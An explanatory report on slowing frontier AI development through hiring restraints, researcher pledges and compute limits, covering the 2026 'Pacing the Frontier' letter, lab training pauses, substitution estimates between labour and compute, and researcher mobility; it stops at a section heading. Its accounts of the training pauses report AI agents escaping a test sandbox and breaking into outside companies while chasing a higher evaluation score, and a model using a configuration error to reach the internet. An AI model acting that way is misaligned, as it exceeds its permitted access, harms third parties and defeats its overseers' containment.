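# Hiring restraints, researcher pledges and compute shortages as ways to slow frontier AI development

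## What would it mean to slow AI development through staff or compute?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known; Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and several Chinese companies compete with them. During 2026, many people who run or staff these companies came to argue publicly that development may have to slow down so that safety research and governments can keep up. Most of them want labs or states to agree on a pace directly. But every lab also depends on two scarce inputs, skilled researchers and compute (the processing power that runs experiments, trains models and serves users). Anyone who can restrict either one may be able to slow a lab indirectly, with or without its managers' consent.

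### What goes into a new model

Work on a new model begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of data. In late 2024, The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* reported that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had told an interviewer this phase alone could last months and take tens of thousands of specialised chips. The lab then fine-tunes the model by having people score its answers and training it further towards answers that score well. Labs also use a more general kind of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a grader, often a program, scores the results. Staff and outside groups then test the model before release.

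Chips and data account for only part of this. Amodei said in the same interview that much of the progress came from dull technical detail, and that the hardest parts were usually writing software and making models run faster. This know-how is held in code, records of failed experiments and people's memories. Researchers who change employers take some of it with them, which is one reason to think hiring affects the pace of the whole field.

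Labs have begun to use compute for work that staff used to do. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The more research a lab can do with its chips, the less it loses when a researcher leaves.

### The levers and who can use them

A lever is an action someone can take to change the pace of AI development. Different people can take the actions that work through staff or compute.

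| Lever | Who can use it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| No-hire (or no-poach) agreement | Employers together | Labs agree not to recruit or hire each other's staff |
| Non-compete | An employer, by contract | An employee may not work for a rival for a set time after leaving |
| Retention commitment | An employer and its staff | A promise, contract or payment keeps people at their present lab |
| Refusal pledge | A single researcher | The researcher promises not to join a lab, to leave it, or not to do capability research |
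| Conditional pledge | Many researchers | The same promise, which binds only once a stated number of others have made it |
| Collective stoppage | The staff of one or more labs | Employees stop work together |
| Limit on compute | Governments, suppliers, or labs acting together | Someone caps or withholds the chips or processing power that labs can use |

Hiring restraints mostly keep researchers where they are, so they can slow the field only if movement between labs was speeding it up. Researchers who refuse to do capability research take labour away from work that makes models more able, as distinct from safe. The effect of their refusal depends on replaceability, meaning how fully someone else would do the work of the person who left. A limit on compute leaves researchers in their jobs but restricts what they can run.

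### Three meanings of "slow"

Slowing AI development can mean at least three things. One lab may fall behind its own schedule. The date at which *any* lab reaches a given capability may move back, which is a frontier-wide slowdown. Or development may continue everywhere at a lower rate.

The first two come apart easily. Suppose lab A would reach some capability in January and lab B in April. If A stops work for six weeks, it still arrives first, and the frontier slips by six weeks. If A stops for six months, B gets there in April; the frontier has slipped by three months, and the rest of A's pause has cost A its lead without buying anyone time. If B is the lab that stops, the frontier does not move at all. A pause at the leading lab therefore delays the frontier by the length of the pause or by the gap to the next lab, whichever is shorter. (The sum assumes that B keeps its own pace. B might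 speed up by hiring A's staff, or lose speed because it has less to copy.)

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, by Amodei's rough estimates, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If those estimates are right, a single American lab that slowed down could delay frontier AI by a few months at most. All the American labs together could delay it by six to 12 months, or longer if Chinese labs slowed down too.

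With a lower rate of progress, by contrast, the time gained grows for as long as the restraint lasts. If the whole field ran at four-fifths of its former speed, a year's progress would take 15 months, and two years' progress would take 30.

People who want a slowdown usually want more time for safety research and for governments to act. That requires delaying the date when any frontier lab first builds a dangerous system, since the danger begins with the first such system. Delaying only one lab has a narrower use, which is to give that company time to repair its own safeguards.

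It is less clear how much time would be enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could learn little from the weak models of that period about controlling stronger ones. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that "an extra year or two" before critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if labs used it for alignment, the work of making models act as their developers intend. By his figures, American labs could gain at most one year without China's cooperation. A larger lead over China would allow a longer slowdown, which helps to explain why he also supports restrictions on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes.

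### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Two announcements in the summer of 2026 made slowing AI development a practical question. On June 4, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing development. According to Axios, it was the first frontier lab to do so explicitly. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.

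A week later, on July 28, employees of the frontier labs published a short open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

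In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of names that day and counted 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic supplied 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total had reached 1,224 by the next day, and Willison later gave it as 1,324. According to a calculation that thezvi quotes, based on LinkedIn headcounts, the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Those shares understate the letter's weight because senior people signed at much higher rates. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

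Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told her that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one. The letter is a petition, and the signers promised nothing about their own work. The number of signers is a poor guide to how many would refuse to do capability research, because signing is a much smaller sacrifice than losing a job.

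They also disagree about what should come next. One OpenAI signer, Vie McCoy, wrote that she was "not in favor of stopping". Her colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the wording was too soft to convey the danger. thezvi agrees the wording is soft and thinks it had to be to get so many people to sign.

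Axios calls the problem behind the appeal to Washington a prisoner's dilemma, in which every lab might be safer if all slowed together, but any lab that slows alone risks losing to the rest. The experts Nolan consulted say labs want a neutral party to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

### Amodei's three steps, and the replies

In September Amodei went further than the letter and called for a slower pace now. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement). His second was the attack on Hugging Face, which convinced him that a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage within six to 12 months. He defines "pacing" as companies taking adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outsiders confirming that they have done so. It does not mean a halt to training.

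His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, with attention to how anyone would verify compliance.

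Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that the one step Anthropic takes alone in this plan lets others watch the company, which does not slow anything. Any slowdown depends on the second and third steps. For the second, Amodei wants the US government to grant an antitrust waiver so that competitors can discuss the matter at all. Even the first step has proved harder than it looked. Anthropic has begun work with embedded evaluators, but thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that they do not have the full access of employees, partly because labs have trade secrets to protect.

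Other lab heads responded quickly. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman agreed with the call for pacing and said OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Musk endorsed the essay but said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a product may prevent misuse, but it does not delay when a lab gains the capability, and the lab can still use the unreleased model to build the next one.

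President Trump refused, saying "Whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, who also quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* describing the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. A few days before Alberto's essay came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had argued that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him. The same article reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July letter, resigned, declining to contribute to the race any longer. His individual refusal is one of the staff levers in its simplest form.

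### The training pauses of 2026

While the argument went on, both leading companies held back some of their training. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, and Axios reported that the pause covered parts of its frontier-model development.

A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, and resumed both 11 days later, on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it cut its training environments off from the internet and had teams of agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*,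 published on October 23, describes this work. A day earlier, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, based on a review earlier in the year. They had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI's eleven-day pause was short compared with a gap of a few months between labs, but on November 30 the company wrote that it had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI used this to argue for common standards that would require every developer to show adequate safeguards before passing the next capability threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that such rules would let a company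 be careful without losing ground to rivals.

Anthropic announced a longer delay on the same day. It postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if safety and security work had not advanced enough by then. OpenAI had reacted to incidents, but Amodei said no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted Anthropic's decision. The delay is partial. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that smaller research projects continue, and Anthropic had announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as recently as November 9.

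These episodes show that a frontier lab can stop a large part of its training for more than a week and start again. They provide little evidence about hiring restraints, researcher pledges or compute shortages, because managers made each decision and nobody outside the company withheld people or chips. The effect on the frontier was probably also small. OpenAI's September pause could have delayed it by at most 11 days, and only if OpenAI was ahead at the time.

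Anthropic's delay includes staff transfers. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and Mathur reports that it is now moving more than 100 others. These transfers take researchers away from capability research without anyone resigning, and the employer can reverse them at any time.

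Amodei's follow-up essay also describes a small experiment with the third kind of slowing, a lower rate. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost absurdly small. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total 84 days. Amodei proposes a longer wait for the whole industry, initially 60 to 90 days. Over six generations, that would add at most 12 to 18 months, and less if researchers kept working with the previous model during each wait.

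## How much does AI progress depend on researchers, and how much on compute?

Anthropic kept its chips when it transferred staff, and OpenAI kept its researchers during its September pause. How much a lab loses in either case depends on how well the input it still has can substitute for the one it lacks. Economists have a standard formula for this kind of substitution, and several people have applied it to AI research.

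### A formula with two inputs

`Y = [a·L^r + (1 − a)·C^r]^(1/r)`, with `r = (s − 1)/s`

Y is a lab's research output over some period, L is its research labour and C is its compute. Each is expressed as a multiple of its present level, so all three equal 1 today. The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output responds to labour at today's mix of labour and compute. If a is 0.5, losing 1% of the researchers reduces output by about 0.5%. Compute has the remaining weight, 1 − a.

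The last quantity, s, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other (r in the formula is calculated from s). At s = 0 the inputs are perfect complements, as pilots and aircraft are for an airline. If an airline with just enough pilots for its planes loses a fifth of its pilots, it must ground a fifth of its fleet. When s is below 1, economists call the inputs complements, and a fixed amount of compute caps output however many researchers the lab hires. When s is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and the lab could in principle carry on with either one alone. When s is exactly 1, the formula simplifies to Y = L^a × C^(1−a).

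Suppose that a is 0.5, compute stays the same and a fifth of the researchers leave, so L falls from 1 to 0.8. If the elasticity s is 0.5, then r is −1 and output falls to 1 / (0.5/0.8 + 0.5), or 0.889, a loss of 11%. If s is 1, output is the square root of 0.8, or 0.894, and if s is 2, it is 0.897. Raising the elasticity fourfold, from 0.5 to 2, therefore reduces the loss by less than one percentage point.

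If 80% of researchers leave, output falls to 33% of its old level when s is 0.5, 45% when s is 1 and 52% when s is 2. After such a large loss, it matters a great deal how easily compute can replace researchers, because most of their work must be done with compute or left undone. After a small loss, s makes little difference, and output falls by roughly the share of researchers who leave multiplied by labour's weight.

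Nobody knows the real weight, and 0.5 is only a convenient number. The table repeats the sums with a weight of 0.2.

| Labour's weight (a) | Researchers who leave | Output left if s = 0.5 | Output left if s = 1 | Output left if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 89% | 89% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 33% | 45% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 56% | 72% | 79% |

With the lower weight (a = 0.2), a lab that loses a fifth of its researchers loses only 4 to 5% of its output. The same assumption makes compute more important, so losing a fifth of its compute reduces the lab's output by 16 to 17%. Anyone who thinks hiring restraints and resignations would hardly slow a lab, because machines now do most of the work, should therefore expect limits on compute to slow it considerably.

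The rule about small losses doesn't hold when s is close to zero. In that case, a lab with exactly as many researchers as its chips can keep busy loses 20% of its output when a fifth of them leave. If the lab has more researchers than its chips can keep busy, the same departures don't reduce its output, because they only shorten the queue for the machines.

A loss of 10 or 11% is a small slowdown, since a year's progress would take about 13 and a half months. The formula also treats all researchers as equally good and covers only one lab, so it leaves out the labour a rival gains if the people who leave go there.

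### What the labs' spending suggests about the weights

A company that can buy as much as it likes of both inputs will keep buying until the last dollar spent on either adds the same amount of research. In that case, labour's share of research spending equals its weight in the formula. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this share to estimate labour's weight for research in general. Labour makes up around 70% of R&D spending in data from the US National Science Foundation, which suggests a weight of 0.7. With that weight, losing a fifth of the researchers would reduce output by 14 to 15%.

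AI developers spend a much smaller share on people. Epoch AI, a research institute, took figures from the stock market listing documents of two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026. MiniMax spent $142 million on compute for research and development and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half of that year. Staff made up 25% of this combined spending at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai. The staff costs appear to cover all employees, so the share spent on researchers is probably lower.

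The accounts of the large American labs are harder to interpret. Anthropic's compute bill, for example, includes the cost of serving customers, so it doesn't directly measure what the company spends on research. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of operating expenses of $12.65 billion, which leaves $5.3 billion for staff and everything else. In the first half of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. The revenue and operating loss in the same article imply total costs of about $17 billion. Sales, marketing and partnerships accounted for $3.2 billion of this, so at most $4.8 billion went to staff if that item does not overlap with compute.

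Much of OpenAI's pay is in stock. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) put the average base salary in 2025 at $310,000 and the headcount at 3,000 in mid-2025 and 4,000 at the end of the year. OpenAI awarded its employees $6 billion in stock that year. Its salaries for all of 2024, excluding stock, were $700 million. Sevilla and colleagues assume that 40% of staff costs go to running existing models. If the other 60% goes to research and development, the R&D share of the stock awards alone is $3.6 billion, about a quarter of the $15 billion they estimate OpenAI spent on R&D in 2025.

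These figures make a weight of 0.2 to 0.3 a fair first guess, but the shortcut behind it assumes a free market in both researchers and compute. A lab that cannot get all the chips it wants would pay more than the going price for another one, so compute matters more than its share of spending suggests. Salaries are also an uncertain guide to what researchers contribute. A lab may pay a researcher partly to keep her away from a competitor, in which case her salary overstates what she adds to its own research. Her salary may also understate her contribution, if she has one idea a year that is worth many times what anyone earns.

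### Two estimates that disagree

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate s for AI labs directly, and they present the result as a first attempt. They gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. They took headcounts from a commercial database and compute prices from chip rental rates. They took wages from the financial statements of DeepMind and, for a few years, OpenAI, and filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.

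The method estimates s from how labs respond to prices. Over the decade, compute became far cheaper relative to a researcher's time. A lab should respond by using much more compute per employee if it can easily replace people with machines, and keep that ratio about the same if it can't. If a 1% change in the price ratio leads to a 2% change in compute per employee, s is 2.

Whitfill and Wu ran this test in two ways. The baseline version uses labour and raw compute as inputs, as in the formula above, and gives an estimate for s of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would mean that compute and researchers can easily replace each other. The second version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments. The reasoning is that a lab learns little about its next big model from a test unless the test model is also reasonably large, so each experiment needs more compute as the frontier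 moves. The number of these experiments is the lab's research compute divided by its training compute, multiplied by a factor for how far the lab can extrapolate from smaller tests. This version gives an estimate of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The theory does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value in the example of the pilots and the aircraft.

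The two versions reach opposite conclusions from the same history because they use different prices. The baseline version uses the price of computation, which fell while labs bought much more of it per employee, so labs appear to have substituted compute for researchers. The other version uses the price of a single near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because models grew so quickly. Labs still spent a rising share of their money on compute rather than people, which suggests that they could not easily replace compute with researchers.

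The weakest part of the data is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu could not observe. They had one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every lab in every year. This is a serious problem for the second version, because if research compute is always a third of training compute, every lab can run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, and the input whose effect they want to measure never varies. Training compute is also on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why the equation accounts for 98% of the variation. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

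Later work casts doubt on the ratio. Epoch AI concluded from media reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai. There is no particular reason to think the ratio stayed the same over the years. If it had, an error in its value would do little harm.

The baseline version has a different weakness. Labs bought more compute partly because they had discovered that larger models work better, and they might have done so at any price. The regression attributes some of that growth to cheap chips, which probably overstates s. The estimate also drops to 1.49 if Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 if they calculate compute prices differently. They call the results of all these checks qualitatively similar, although an s below 1 would make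 compute and researchers complements rather than substitutes. The second version's estimate stays near or below zero in every check.

Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two. The baseline uses better data, but if it described AI research correctly, the estimate should not have changed when they accounted for training compute, and it changed enormously.

If a lab that gives equal weight to researchers and compute loses a fifth of its researchers, the baseline estimate implies that its output falls by 10%. With an elasticity of zero, output falls by 20%, or not at all if the lab was already short of compute. If four-fifths of the researchers leave, the lab keeps 54% of its output on the baseline estimate and perhaps as little as 20% with an elasticity of zero. Speed would fall by somewhat less than output, because Whitfill and Wu's model includes a penalty for many people working in parallel,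 so halving the research effort less than halves the pace.

If the second version is right, a cap on all of a lab's compute would reduce the size of its experiments and its training runs together. The lab could still run as many near-frontier experiments as before, but the frontier would be lower because the models would be smaller.

### Would more researchers help if compute stood still?

Most of the debate about s concerns what happens when AI systems begin to do the research and research labour grows enormously as a result. That case uses the same formula and depends on the same disputed facts about how labs work. Tom Davidson sets out the arguments in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that he describes as rough.

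Sceptics hold that machine learning is an empirical subject, in which ideas are worth little until they are tested. They cite studies of other industries, such as Oberfield and Raval's, which estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. With equal weights on the two inputs, that would cap AI progress at about six times its present speed, even with unlimited labour of unlimited intelligence. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of the substitution parameter, r, range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a cap between two and 100 times today's speed.

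Davidson thinks those estimates are too pessimistic for AI. Economists usually observe industries in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, so they have never tested the formula on thousandfold changes. They also tend to measure responses over a year or so. Over longer periods, firms reorganise around whichever input is plentiful, and estimates of s are closer to 1. The studies also count additional workers but not better ones, a large omission in research. In a survey of eight AI researchers that he cites, the median guess was that a lab would progress six times faster if all its researchers were as good as its best than if all were of median ability.

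Davidson's most important reply here is to the idea behind Whitfill and Wu's second version. He argues that over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than before. If progress depended strictly on such experiments, it would have slowed, but it did not. This is a good argument against an elasticity of zero but a weaker one against a moderate elasticity, because the number of researchers grew over the same years and may have made up for part of the shortage. Davidson also notes that algorithms improve every year, which lets a lab run more experiments of a given quality on the same chips.

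His own best guess is that r is between −0.2 and 0, which means that s is between 0.83 and 1. He bases this mainly on his sense, after talking to researchers, that a cap of ten times the present speed is implausibly low, and others may disagree. The exact value within that range makes little difference to the effect of withdrawing researchers. With equal weights, a lab that lost 80% of its staff would keep 42% of its output if s is 0.83 and 45% if s is 1. Small differences in s start to matter when labour grows by several orders of magnitude, which is why people who study automated research argue about them so much. The question is still open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a recent model of automated research, cites Whitfill and Wu on the possibility that experimental compute is a bottleneck but leaves the matter to future research.

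Researchers at the labs mostly say that compute is the tighter constraint. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that each of their colleagues was replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Research labour would increase 900-fold, while compute would keep growing at its existing rate. Most of the five thought that the time experiments take to run would be the main obstacle. One said that their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for machines.

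Even so, they expected progress to be between two and 20 times faster. One thought that three years of progress would take two years, and another thought that 60 years of progress would take three. With equal weights, a 900-fold increase in labour doubles output if s is 0.5 and multiplies it by 20 if s is about 0.93. The interviewees' estimates therefore imply that labour and compute are complements, but they disagreed widely about how strong the bottleneck is. Interviews with five people whom the interviewers knew through their own networks cannot settle that disagreement, and the question they were asked was a strange one.

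The interviews also suggest that s may not have a single value, because small and large experiments have different bottlenecks. Small experiments use little compute and are limited by the time it takes someone to write the code. Large ones use so many chips that coding is a small part of the cost, and teams have usually removed the bugs at a smaller scale first. A shortage of engineers would therefore mainly delay small experiments, while a shortage of compute would delay large ones. It is uncertain how far small experiments can replace large ones, because some methods work only at scale. One interviewee gave the example of training on human feedback, which works on GPT-3 but may do nothing for a model as small as GPT-2.

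A larger set of interviews had similar results. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from labs and universities in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in five. One scientist at a frontier lab instead called human time "a very key constraint on progress". The interviewers asked what might hold up *automated* research, not what slows labs down today. They invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part.

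Fifteen of the 25 distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI systems. Many called this ability creativity or "research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth the compute. If they are right, a lab that is short of chips needs people who choose well even more. A few such people might then matter more than many competent engineers, which a formula based only on headcount would not reflect.

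### When scientists or their equipment disappear

The effects of scientists and equipment on a department's research are hard to separate in ordinary data, because the best departments attract good scientists and good equipment at once. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, separated them by studying German universities, where the Nazi government dismissed scientists, most of them Jewish, and Allied bombing later destroyed facilities. Both the dismissals and the bombing hit some departments much harder than others, for reasons that had little to do with how the departments' research was going.

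When a department lost 10% of its scientific staff, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how far departments ordinarily differ) and did not recover in the long run. Losing 10% of its facilities lowered output temporarily, by 0.05 standard deviations. Output fell much more when the dismissed scientists were stars.

Losing people thus did about four times as much harm as losing the same proportion of buildings and equipment. In a formula with only these two inputs, that would put labour's weight at roughly 0.8, far above anything the accounts of AI companies suggest. This figure probably does not apply to AI. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Waldinger cautions that research has since come to rely much more on expensive equipment, such as particle accelerators. A theorist whose office is bombed can still work at home. Researchers at a frontier lab depend on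 equipment much more, as particle physicists do, because they cannot train a model without chips.

The lasting effect of losing scientists may carry over better to AI labs. Buildings can be replaced with money and time, but good scientists are drawn partly by good departments, so a department that has lost its best people has more trouble attracting others. An AI lab that lost its leading researchers might have the same trouble, although it can offer salaries that no German university could. However, Waldinger measured the losses of individual departments, and many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad. Britain and the United States gained part of what Germany lost, and AI labs may similarly benefit when researchers leave a competitor.

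*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) followed the collaborators of 112 eminent academics who died unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rates fell by 5 to 8% on average and stayed down. A leading researcher evidently makes others more productive, so losing one reduces output by more than that researcher's own work. The formula omits this effect because it counts a departing star as one unit of labour like any other.

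Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that when eminent life scientists died, their collaborators again published less in the field, but people who had never worked with them published markedly more. The newcomers' articles were also disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Established figures can evidently keep others out of a subject, if only because others are reluctant to compete with them.

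AI labs may be less open to this kind of renewal. Anyone can read a dead biologist's papers and take up the problem, but much of a lab's knowledge is secret and the experiments need its chips. But several labs pursue much the same goals at the same time, so work that stops at one may well be under way at another. The stars in both studies stopped working altogether, so their deaths are a better comparison for a researcher who refuses to do capability research than for one who changes employer.

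## How often do researchers move between labs, and what do they take with them?

When researchers give up capability research, every lab loses the chance to hire them for it. But most of the well-known people who have left frontier labs kept working on AI, often for a direct competitor. Supporters of hiring restraints assume that such moves speed up the field as a whole. Whether they do depends on how common the moves are and on what people take with them.

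### How many leave, and where they go

The most widely quoted figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and helps them recruit. It used public LinkedIn profiles, which people fill in themselves, to work out how many of a company's hires were still there two years later. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives the hiring period as 2021 to early 2023. Anthropic was a small start-up then, so its retention rate covers several hundred people at most, all hired before the bidding for AI researchers reached its present level. Meta's figure covers the whole company because its AI staff have no separate LinkedIn page.

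SignalFire also found that about eight engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for each one who went the other way, and that between DeepMind and Anthropic the ratio was almost 11 to one in Anthropic's favour. It doesn't say how many people either ratio is based on, and it notes that DeepMind was older and larger than Anthropic, with more people ready to move. SignalFire (2026) gives no new retention figures for individual labs.

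More recently, Zeki, a British company, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reports the results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

| Lab | Hires still there after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
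| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | Not given |

The ratio of arrivals to departures reflects a lab's growth as well as its staff's loyalty. A lab that doubles its staff every year will have a high ratio even if people leave at an ordinary rate. If the growth rates in the table held in 2025, the ratios imply that about 4% of Anthropic's researchers and engineers left that year, and 14% of OpenAI's. SignalFire's retention rates imply yearly losses of about 11% at Anthropic and 18% at OpenAI. The two sources cover different years and different kinds of staff, so the exact rates are uncertain, but in both, people leave OpenAI more often than Anthropic. By either estimate, more than four-fifths of each lab's staff stay in a given year.

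DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures has changed most, from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 now. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind is still growing, but specialists in language and multimodal models made up a larger share of leavers (19.2%) than of joiners (15.6%). Zeki's data leave out managers and executives, so they may miss some of the most senior moves.

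The list of leading employers of AI staff was changing quickly well before this contest. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps moves between companies from 2010 to 2022, using about 535 million employment records. In the United States, 73% of the companies most central to the movement of AI workers kept that position from one year to the next, compared with 91% for other workers. Most of these companies were not AI developers; the ten most central in 2022 included Walmart and General Motors.

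The most technically important people at a lab may move more often than average. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that they rarely stay anywhere for long, and cites Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI after two to four years.

### Pay and vesting

Base salaries for senior software engineers at Anthropic run from $350,000 to $850,000, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. Stock is often worth far more. Pay has risen just as steeply in China. An ordinary algorithm researcher there now expects at least 2 million yuan a year (roughly $280,000), twice as much as a year earlier, according to 华尔街见闻's report on the competition for AI staff, *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. A handful of people at each large company make more than 100 million yuan, according to the same report.

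Companies usually hand over stock in stages, called vesting, and an employee who leaves early loses whatever has not vested. Most of Anthropic's restricted stock units (promises of shares) vest over four years of service, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains. If an award vests evenly, someone who leaves after one year loses three-quarters of it. Until Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, the units also depended on the listing going ahead.

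Most of Anthropic's staff are still early in this schedule. The company grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. More than four-fifths of its staff had therefore worked there for less than two years. Staff who qualified could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and another 35% after the annual results.

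The listing could weaken this hold on employees as well as strengthen it. Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*, a Vietnamese article that relays CNN's reporting, reports that about 5,100 employees, or 96% of the workforce, have more than $1 million in stock, and about 600 have more than $100 million. Andrew Benson, whose company Hill.com tracks private shareholdings, told CNN that very few people had left, because they knew what they would give up. That was true while the price was rising and nobody could freely sell. Someone who already has $100 million can afford to forfeit the rest to start a company or stop working on AI.

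### Meta's recruiting drive of 2025

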